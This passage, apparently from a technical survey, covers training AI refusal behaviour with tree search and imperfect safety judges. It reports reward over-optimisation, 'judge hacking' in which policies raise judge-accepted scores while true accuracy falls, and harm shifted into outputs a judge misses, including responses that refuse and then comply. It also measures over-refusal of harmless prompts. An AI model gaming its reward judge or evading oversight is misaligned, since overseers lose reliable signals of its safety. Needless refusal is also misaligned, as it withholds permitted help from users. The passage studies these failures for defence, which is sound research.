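Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain followed a different formula but also rose and then fell. Simple random noise cannot produce the fall, so the small models must have had other kinds of errors. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A penalty for drifting from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping early.

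More recent work ties the useful amount of optimisation to the judge's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $K$ is the allowed distance from the original policy (the square of $d$ above). $M$ is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further does not raise the limit.

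More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 35%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, this scaling accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. The theory covers only preferences that come from the true rewards, with or without random noise. It doesn't cover a judge trained on labels that consistently mark some kind of harm as acceptable.

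Such a blind spot gets more dangerous as the search gets wider. Under STAIR's reward, a detailed harmful answer that the judge passes gets 3, the highest possible score, while a plain refusal might get 1.5. A search for the highest-scoring answer would then choose the harmful answer over the refusal. If 1% of the policy's answers to a harmful request are of this kind, the chance that at least one appears is 4% among 4 answers, 15% among 16 and 47% among 64.

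*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses the same effect for process reward models. A search that keeps only the top-scoring partial solution fails whenever a dead end outscores every partial solution that could still succeed, and each extra dead end makes this more likely. The paper's remedy is to keep several partial solutions that score highly and differ from each other. This needs no retraining and improved search by 17% to 35% on average in mathematics. Keeping varied branches should also help in refusal training if the judge's errors are limited to one style of answer.

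### Where an exact final check corrects the search

When AlphaZero's network overrated a position, the games that followed tended to end in losses, and training on those exact results lowered the estimate. Formal proofs also have an exact final check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a compiler checks every step. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) describes a tree search in which each node is a failed proof with the compiler's error messages, and each branch is an attempt to repair it. A learned value model predicts which failed proofs are most worth repairing. If it predicts wrongly, the search wastes some attempts but cannot accept a false proof.

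The value model mattered less than the repairs. On 660 problems from the Putnam university mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 41 with 256 independent attempts at each. After training on repairs, it solved 104 when the search chose nodes at random and 110 when the value model chose them. On a set of textbook problems, a smaller model did slightly worse with value guidance (15.4%) than with random choice (15.6%). The paper leaves open whether the approach would work with less reliable checks. Even Lean's guarantee is limited, because the compiler cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

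An exact check also makes it safe to train on selected failures. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts tree search inside the training of a mathematics model and scores each finished solution +1 if correct and −1 if not. When a round of search finds no correct solution, the method trains on the wrong solution the policy was most confident in. This worked better than picking a wrong solution at random.

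Using this rule with a safety judge would be risky. If a policy already refuses well, many of the confident answers that the judge marks as harmful will be harmless, and training on those labels would teach the policy to over-refuse.

### When search falls behind plain sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured how well search works when an unreliable model chooses which branches to keep. The experiments used beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel. At each step, the policy wrote eight continuations of every partial solution, a verifier scored them all, and the search kept the best and permanently dropped the rest. One kind of verifier predicted whether a partial solution would end correctly, and another judged whether the steps so far were correct. The paper compared beam search with repeated sampling,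 in which the policy writes complete solutions independently, by measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

Search beat repeated sampling when each method produced a single solution, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling overtook search between 4 and 16 solutions, and at 32, search trailed by about 5 to nearly 30 points. The table shows the difference on competition mathematics for one 7-billion-parameter model and the verifier that predicted final correctness.

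| Problems | Search minus sampling, 1 solution | Search minus sampling, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Middle level | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

The verifier was the main cause. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer at some step. Repeated sampling cannot fail this way because it never drops partial solutions. The comparison makes search look better than it is on small budgets, since each solution that search finished required eight candidates at every step.

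Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. In the first, they chose branches at random, favoring those with higher scores, which made the search 1.6 to 11.8 points more likely to keep a viable branch. In the second, they completed each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the completed solution instead of the partial one, which gained 1.7 to 6.0 points. The second result supports the usual practice in refusal trees of scoring only finished answers.

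Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found further support for this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They compared search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a matching process reward model. Near the end of a solution, the reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was only 0.37. Best-of-N with eight solutions reached 72.7% accuracy. MCTS, which used scores only for finished solutions, reached 71.2% and had the best average rank among the tree searches. A search that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution reached 46.0%. No tree search did significantly better than Best-of-N.

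Yu and colleagues' result applies only in part to refusal training, which they did not study. Under their coverage measure, a problem is solved if any of 32 solutions is correct, which is useful only if something can identify the correct one. An answer key can do that in mathematics, but refusal training has to rely on the judge.

The typical failure would also differ from that in mathematics. A policy with some safety training writes safe answers easily, so a search is unlikely to discard all of them. It is more likely to discard the harmful branches the judge recognises and keep the ones it misses. The tree would then offer little contrast between safe and harmful answers to train on, and the remaining harmful answers would have high scores. There is therefore more reason to keep low-scoring branches in refusal training than in mathematics.

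### How small errors compound, and what backtracking repairs

A search that relies on scores for unfinished text can also accumulate small errors over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows this with a toy language of three letters. The policy writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. With perfect value estimates, a sampler would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimate is instead 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, a sampler that weights each letter by its estimated value writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

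This distortion is hard to notice over 100 letters, but it grows with length. The largest difference between the correct and the distorted probability of any event is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, where the maximum is 1. With a relative error of $\varepsilon$ and a length of $H$, it grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears the maximum. Every answer is still acceptable, but the answers appear in the wrong proportions. Similarly, a safety judge with a slight preference for apologetic sentences might not let any harmful answers through, yet it could fill the training data with long apologies.

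In a second example, the estimates lag one step behind, so the score after each step reflects only the steps before it. This score can't help choose the current step, but it shows whether the previous one was a mistake. Something similar could happen in the email example if the judge gave a good score when the model accepted the user's claim, and a bad one only when the model began listing ways to get in. A sampler that only moves forward cannot go back and correct the earlier step.

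The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, can go back. It walks around the tree at random. At each node it can move to a continuation, with a weight equal to the policy's probability for that continuation times its estimated value. It can also return to the parent node, with a weight equal to the current node's own estimated value. (On half of its turns it stays where it is, for technical reasons.)

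If a node has an estimated value of 0.5 and two equally likely continuations valued at 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 0.4 and 0.1 for going forward and 0.5 for going back, so the walk is equally likely to advance or retreat. This is always true when the estimates are correct, because a node's value then equals the average of its continuations' values. If the estimate of 0.5 was too high and both continuations are valued at 0.1, going forward has a total weight of 0.1 against 0.5 for going back, so the walk retreats five times out of six.

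As a result, errors at intermediate nodes affect how long the walk takes but not which finished answers it favours in the long run. Those probabilities depend only on the policy and the final score. The strongest guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- Every estimate for an unfinished answer is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, in either direction.
- The score for a finished answer is exactly right.

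The number of steps in the walk then grows roughly with $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, so estimates that can be off by a factor of two require up to 16 times as many steps as perfect ones. The walk may also stop partway through an answer and have to start again, which multiplies the number of steps by another factor of about $H$.

A second guarantee requires only that errors be limited on average, not that the final score be exact. It is weaker, ensuring only that answers typical of the ideal policy keep a reasonable share of the probability. It does not limit how often the algorithm produces harmful answers that the judge passes.

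Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on toy problems, bracket matching and short Python test cases, but not on refusal. On the Python task, VGB came closer than forward-only sampling to the correct distribution of test-case lengths (an error of 69.8 against 92.2). The two methods matched the correct distribution of test-case types about equally well.

In refusal training, the final score comes from a judge that makes errors, so the assumption of an exact score fails. Backtracking would remove the errors that build up during the search but reproduce the judge's errors in full. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers to a request are harmful, and that the algorithm ends up sampling only from answers the judge passes. If the judge rejects 5% of safe answers and passes 15% of harmful ones, 1.7% of the sampled answers are harmful. If it passes 80% of harmful ones, that figure rises to 8.6%. Running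 the algorithm for longer does not lower either figure.

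## Measuring the judge's errors before and during training

More search does not remove a judge's errors, so a trainer has to measure them. One test beforehand is not enough, because training changes what the policy writes and may shift it towards the kinds of harm that the judge misses. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, set out a procedure with four stages:

1. Before training, fix the question that the judge will answer and how confident it must be for its verdict to stand.
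2. Test the judge on responses that people have labeled.
3. During training, track the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes.
4. At the end, have people label a sample of the policy's responses.

They applied it mainly to Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability and no explanation. They set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the results, so the same experiments can't confirm that those criteria work.

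### Fixing the question and the threshold

Jev gives each response a probability $p$ of being harmful, and its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.93. A response with $p = 0.02$ has a confidence of 0.98 and passes, while one with $p = 0.30$ has a confidence of 0.70, so the trainer can send it to a stronger and more expensive judge. A confident miss is a harmful response that passes with a confidence at or above the threshold, so the trainer doesn't send it to the stronger judge.

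This arrangement works well if most errors fall among the uncertain verdicts. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had Jev choose the better of two responses, only 19% of Jev's errors on one benchmark and 11% on another were confident verdicts.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which the confident verdicts matched human labels at least 95% of the time on 100 responses. They excluded these responses from all later tests. The threshold is rough, because even if all 100 verdicts were confident, an accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. When a new version of Jev came out, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two responses. They kept 0.93, since the new version still met the 95% requirement.

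The wording of the judge's question should stay fixed during training too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the policies given to judges of AI agents without changing their meaning. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the judges' usual variation between runs. A trainer who improves the question's wording halfway through can't tell whether a change in scores came from the model or from the new wording.

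### Testing the judge on labeled responses

Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 1,609 responses that three people had labeled, from the test set released with the *WildGuard* safety classifier (2024). Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones.

Overall accuracy would have hidden this. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, so even with 30 errors it was about 98% accurate on them. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by five to one in this set, and Jev judges them well. The 95% rule for the threshold is therefore a poor measure of misses, and a trainer needs to count misses and false alarms separately. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but it would send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

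Adding a one-sentence assurance of safety to a harmful response changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts and none of its confident ones. Repeating the tests on the new version of Jev, with 4,324 labeled responses, cost only $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one.

Labeled responses also allow a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones. If the judge raises false alarms on a share $a$ of harmless responses, misses a share $b$ of harmful ones and passes a share $m$ of everything, the share that is really safe is

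$$\frac{m-b}{1-a-b}$$

Correcting for the judge's error rates gives a better estimate of how safe a policy is overall. It does not improve the search, because applying the same correction to every branch leaves their order unchanged. Correcting the order would require separate error rates for each branch.

Those rates can also change a lot when the responses come from a different source. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that four models gave to plain harmful requests and to automated attacks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, three of the four judges scored between 51% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. For plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on a larger Gemma model. Changing the judge's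 threshold did not help much.

These figures overstate how bad the judges are on ordinary data. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The sample also omits harmful responses that this other judge missed. However, it resembles what a search for failures produces. The Best-of-N attack, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack but was the least successful after correcting for false alarms. A tree search that uses a simulated adversary to look for harmful endings could collect false alarms in the same way. The labeled test set should therefore include responses from the actual policy to the actual adversary.

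### Tracking the harm that passes

The judge that provides the reward cannot also be used to measure the errors it misses. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) demonstrated this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using a small model to answer math questions and a stronger one to check the answers. They repeatedly retrained the small model on corrected versions of the answers the checker had rejected. The error rate measured with the checker stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

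*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar gap with GRPO. During training, the share of one small model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's real accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the more accurate judges tended to be fooled less.

Lee and colleagues therefore used two other judges only for measurement. The main one was Qwen3Guard, whose "controversial" label they counted as safe, and the second was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. The reward was $1-p$ for harmful prompts, and 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal for borderline and ordinary prompts.

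They track two measures, both using the measuring judge's view of what is harmful:

- The share is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful responses to harmful prompts.
- The amount is the number of confident misses divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts.

In one Llama run, about 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts were harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed 15 of them. In the second half of training, about 30 of every 1,000 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 5. The share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18%, but because there were fewer harmful responses, the ones it confidently passed fell from 1.5% to 0.5% of all responses to harmful prompts.

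Whether training may continue depends on the change in the amount of harm the judge misses. If the 95% interval for that change lies entirely below zero, the reward passes. If it lies entirely above zero, the policy has shifted more harm into outputs where the judge can't detect it, and the trainer needs a different judge or a different form of reward. If the interval includes zero, the trainer has to use human labels to decide.

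The table shows the Llama runs for three rewards, as measured by Qwen3Guard. Each reward had two runs with different random seeds.

| Reward for harmful prompts | Share, early → late | Amount, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, run 1 | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict, run 2 | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
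| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 3% → 55% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 2% → 33% | 0.16% → 0.21% |

Altogether, 11 runs across the two models used Jev's probability, some with an extra reward for helpfulness or different training settings. The amount fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. The share rose in 9. Training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't, so less harm remained, but it was harder for Jev to detect. More training with the same judge will probably bring less and less improvement.

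The share is misleading by itself. In the WildGuard runs, it rose greatly because nearly all the harm that WildGuard could detect had disappeared, while the amount hardly changed. These runs also show why one measuring judge isn't enough. Measured with gpt-oss, the amount rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

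### Why a yes-or-no reward did worse

With the yes-or-no reward, which was 1 if the same judge's $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, passed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown this increase. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered harmfully fell from 29% to between 16% and 17%.

The likely explanation is that groups with equal scores provide no training signal. Suppose eight responses have probabilities of harm between 0.01 and 0.40. The yes-or-no reward is 1 for all of them, so every advantage is zero. The probability reward ranges from 0.99 down to 0.60, so GRPO makes the response with the highest probability of harm less likely. On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability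 reward, so the probability reward produced three to four times as many groups with a training signal.

Lee and colleagues also report that rewards within useful groups varied much more under the yes-or-no reward (a standard deviation of 0.41 against 0.06). This difference probably matters less, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Missing signal can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-4o-mini gave yes-or-no verdicts for the Qwen model, the amount fell slightly in both runs even though about 85% of groups had no signal. On Llama, the increase under Jev's yes-or-no reward was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. The second measuring judge's scores did not confirm this pattern. I would still use probabilities where a judge provides them, but the evidence against yes-or-no rewards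 comes from two runs of one model.

The probability reward reduced helpfulness. In comparisons judged by gpt-oss, Llama's answers beat the untrained model's only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts raised these rates to 59% and 53%, and harmful answers on HarmBench fell to 2% and 3%. Over-refusal remained a problem, especially for Qwen. With the added reward, Qwen refused 70% and 27% of a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, up from 18% before training.

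### Why a second judge is weak insurance

The judges often missed the same responses, so a second judge would catch fewer of the first one's misses than if their errors were independent. Of the 267 harmful responses in the labeled test, Jev confidently missed 30 and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, confidently missed 29. They had 15 misses in common, compared with about 3 if their errors had been independent. WildGuard shared 16 of Jev's 30 misses.

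Larger models did little better than Jev on responses from the trained policy. Jev confidently passed 10 responses that one of two human annotators labeled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Because the annotators disagreed on all 10, the larger models may have made the same errors as Jev, or they may have agreed with the other annotator. The 15 and 16 shared misses are stronger evidence, since those labels came from a majority of three people.

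Judges also share errors outside safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models at grading essays, dialogues and other text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

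$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In one test of language understanding it was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues found the same in safety, where judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request and still often wrong.

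Among the responses for which Jev's verdict was uncertain, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger judge, caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. When Lee and colleagues used it for those cases during Llama's training, safety did not clearly improve. Llama refused 50% and 39% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 26% and 16% when Jev was the only judge.

### How far people disagree

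The last stage depends on people, and they disagree too. Two annotators labeled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. Of the 193 that both could judge, they disagreed on 29, so they agreed 85% of the time. But most responses were harmless, and two people who labeled at random, each with the same overall rate of harmful labels, would have agreed about 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

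$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.21$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The audit included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe or controversial. The annotator whom Lee and colleagues designated to settle disagreements labeled 13% of them harmful. The figure is 33% if a harmful label from either annotator is enough, and zero if both must agree. The measured amount of harm that Jev passed therefore depends heavily on whose judgement counts. By the designated annotator's labels, Qwen3Guard overstated that amount by a factor of seven to nine.

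The audit also found that only 0.1% of responses were harmful when both Jev and Qwen3Guard called them safe. This figure is uncertain because refusals make up 94.5% of such responses, and the annotators read only 15 of those refusals. Finding no harm in 15 refusals is compatible with a true rate as high as 18% among them. A trainer should read more of the apparent refusals, since the WildGuard runs produced many responses that began by refusing and then complied.

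Agreement between annotators depends heavily on which responses they see. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators labeled a random sample of responses to harmful requests and reached a kappa of 0.96. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), kappa was 0.66, and one annotator marked 161 exchanges as harmful while the other marked 103. *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, reports an average of 0.31, with the best agreement on physical harm and stereotyping and the worst on pity (0.09). The audit's 0.21 comes from a sample chosen partly because two judges disagreed about it. People can agree on clear harm, and most disputes are about the borderline responses where tree search finds its contrasts.

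When people disagree about whether an ending is safe, a single yes-or-no label records one side's view as fact, and backup then adds that label to the value of every earlier step. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking each person to mark every answer they consider reasonable, so that a response can count as both acceptable and unacceptable. In their test on toxic comments, the usual method of requiring a single answer selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. In a tree, an ending's score could be the share of people expected to call it safe, and the trainer could drop preference pairs whose order depends on disputed endings.

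### Recording how a label came about

Storing the reasons for each label lets people check the judge's work in more detail. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict. For example, a refusal is justified if the user asks for a method on a sensitive topic, but not if the topic is harmless. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines which of two responses is better.

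Anyone can recompute such a label and see which answer it depends on, but the answer may still be wrong. The model's answers about whether the user wanted explicit steps matched the majority view of six people 76% of the time, and every error was a wrong "yes". For 8 of 200 prompts, the model offered support or declined instead of filling in the form, so those prompts got no label. All 8 were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where mistakes could be most serious.

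The choice of labels affected how often the trained model refused harmless prompts. When the same language model acted as an ordinary judge, it reversed 93 of 443 preferences. Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter model five times on each set of labels. The model refused 40.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when trained on the rule-based labels, and 45.6% when trained on the judge's. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases. The result doesn't show which labels were right. The refusal rates also rely on a simple pattern match to detect refusals.

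Their most useful finding for tree search is that a judge can interpret the same prompt differently when it rereads it with each response. In an earlier version, the model did this in 291 of 481 pairs. Reading the prompt once and reusing the description reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept. Comparing siblings only works if their shared history counts equally for both, and it may not if the judge reinterprets the conversation for each ending. It would therefore make sense to have the judge assess the shared history once per node.

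### From flat groups to trees

Lee and colleagues trained on flat groups of eight complete responses to the same prompt. The idea that their procedure also applies to trees is an inference, and the procedure would need some changes.

Estimates of how much harmful output the judge passes should come from fresh rollouts sampled from the policy without search, because MCTS visits high-scoring branches more often than the policy would. Responses from the same tree share their openings, so the confidence interval must be computed with each tree as one unit, much as Lee and colleagues resampled whole prompts.

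People should label endings from both sides of the preference pairs used in training. An overall miss rate of 11% doesn't show whether the misses are spread evenly or concentrated in one branch, which can then outscore a safer sibling. Reading the highest-scoring branches matters most because the judge's misses collect there during the search.

Probabilities should help in trees too, although averaging already provides some of the same benefit. A node with four endings can have a value of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 even when each verdict is 0 or 1. But if the judge passes all four endings of every branch, every branch has a value of 1 and they can't be ranked. Probabilities would still separate the branches, but very small differences between safe endings may be noise. A minimum gap in value, like the 0.4 that PRISM required for its preference pairs, would keep the policy from learning these small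 differences.

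## Training refusal from trees of reasoning steps and agent actions

STAIR trains a model to reason about a request before it answers or refuses. Its reward formula ranks every safe answer above every harmful one. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents, which are models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Both methods turn trees into step-level preference pairs for DPO, but STAIR uses tree search to find good answers, while COMPASS uses it to find harmful ones and then corrects the steps that led to them.

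### STAIR's warm-up, trees and three rounds

A tree of reasoning steps needs a policy that writes its reasoning in steps. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o respond to 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 ordinary ones, writing each response as a series of titled steps followed by a final answer. For harmful prompts, the final answer was a plain refusal. They removed badly formatted and unsafe responses, then fine-tuned the policy on the rest. This warm-up also teaches the policy to put a marker around each step, and these markers define where one node ends and the next begins.

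The software then builds one tree for each prompt. When the search returns to a node it has already visited, the policy writes four possible next steps. The search picks one at random and follows it to a final answer. The policy rates its own answer, and the search adds the reward to every step on the path. After 200 iterations, the software runs a rollout from each node that hasn't had one. Every step therefore gets a value, but for many steps that value comes from only one rollout.

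To make the four steps differ, the search samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely wording more common. Zhang and colleagues later tested the model by choosing the most likely token at every point. The values in the tree therefore describe a more random version of the policy than the one they tested.

Two sibling steps become a preference pair if the gap between their values exceeds one threshold and the better step's value exceeds another. The second threshold stops DPO from training the policy towards the better of two bad steps. Zhang and colleagues adjusted both thresholds to collect a certain amount of data.

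Zhang and colleagues report that a tree took about 15 seconds to build and a usable pair about 0.47 seconds, which implies roughly 32 pairs per tree. Sampling whole answers and pairing them took about 0.40 seconds per pair, so step pairs take only slightly longer to produce.

DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with a small imitation loss that keeps its output in the step format. The updated policy builds new trees on new prompts, and the process runs for three rounds. Each round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts. Jailbreak prompts appeared only in the second round (1,000) and the third (2,000). The full training took 30 hours on eight GPUs.

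Zhang and colleagues also used the trees to train a process reward model, which can help choose among several answers when the language model is in use. They trained it on 70,000 pairs from the three rounds. Some pairs contain whole answers, and others contain unfinished answers of the same depth that need not share a parent. Pairing across parents suits the reward model because it has to compare unfinished answers with different histories.

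### Where STAIR's improvement came from

The main safety test was StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests with two jailbreak methods, and GPT-4o scored how far each response complied. The goodness score is 1 minus the compliance score, averaged over the two methods. The table also shows how often the model refused highly toxic prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations), how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval (a set of general requests), and its accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems.

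| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongREJECT goodness | WildChat refusals | AlpacaEval wins | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 48% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| After warm-up | 0.65 | 51% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 58% | 34.5% | 86.8% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 69% | 36.2% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 70% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

Safety and helpfulness improved together, which did not happen with ordinary training. DPO on 50,000 pairs of conventional responses raised goodness only to 0.51 and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 15.3%.

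More than half of the gain in goodness (0.25 out of 0.47) came from the warm-up, before the software had built any trees. For Qwen2-7B, the other model in the study, the warm-up supplied three quarters of the gain (0.35 out of 0.47). The format alone doesn't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues prompted the original Llama model to reason step by step, goodness was 0.38, slightly lower than without reasoning. Fine-tuning it on conventional responses gave 0.47, so the examples of reasoning about risk, which GPT-4o wrote, seem to have made the difference. The later rounds need no outside labels, but they start from a policy already trained on a stronger model's output.

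Zhang and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method at a time. One set compared step pairs with whole answers from the same trees, using equal amounts of data:

| Training after the warm-up | StrongREJECT goodness | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 31.2% |
| Imitating whole answers | 0.622 | 28.1% |
| DPO on pairs of whole answers | 0.666 | 32.9% |
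| DPO on pairs of steps | 0.696 | 34.5% |

Step pairs did best on both measures, but they beat whole-answer pairs by only 0.029 on goodness. With 313 requests and two jailbreak methods, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 0.026, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The ranking was the same on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and a set of plainly harmful prompts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

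Both kinds of pair also came from the same searches, so this comparison tests how to use a tree, not whether a tree is better than independent samples. The nearest thing to an independent-sampling baseline is Self-Rewarding, in which the policy generated and rated its own answers for three rounds. It reached a goodness of 0.46, but its answers had no written-out reasoning, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.88 doesn't separate the effect of the trees from that of the warm-up.

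The other set of ablations gives much stronger evidence for repeating the process. When Zhang and colleagues built trees for all the prompts at once and trained in a single round, goodness reached 0.734, compared with 0.880 after three rounds. Training three times as long on the first round's data lowered goodness from 0.696 to 0.675.

The second and third rounds added more (0.10 and 0.08) than the first (0.04), and they were also the rounds with jailbreak prompts, which resemble the test. The single-round version used all the same prompts but scored 0.146 lower than the multi-round version, so the prompts cannot explain that gap. The most likely explanation is that trees built after each round contain the mistakes the policy still makes.

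The exact reward formula mattered little. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions in one round of training on 2,000 prompts, and all four ended with a goodness between 0.663 and 0.675. They take this as support for the versions' shared properties, including the rule that safe answers always rank first. But all four followed that rule, so the experiment can't show that it matters.

### Whether STAIR refuses too much

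Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly. The XSTest prompt set is designed to measure it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and includes harmful requests for contrast. The researchers used only the harmful requests, and the final model refused 99% of them.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with STAIR's Llama model. The STAIR model answered only 64.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 93.6% for the original model. Its average across three over-refusal tests fell from 93.3% to 77.0%. Its accuracy on mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed, so it refused more harmless prompts without losing ability.

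The same tests confirmed that STAIR improves safety, though by how much depends on the judge. Averaged over undisguised StrongREJECT requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, three judges rated STAIR's safety at 0.82, 0.89 and 0.95, and the original model's at 0.50, 0.58 and 0.65. The judges' scores differed far more on one kind of jailbreak, in which an attacking model adapts to the policy's replies. They rated STAIR at 0.42, 0.68 and 0.88 on it.

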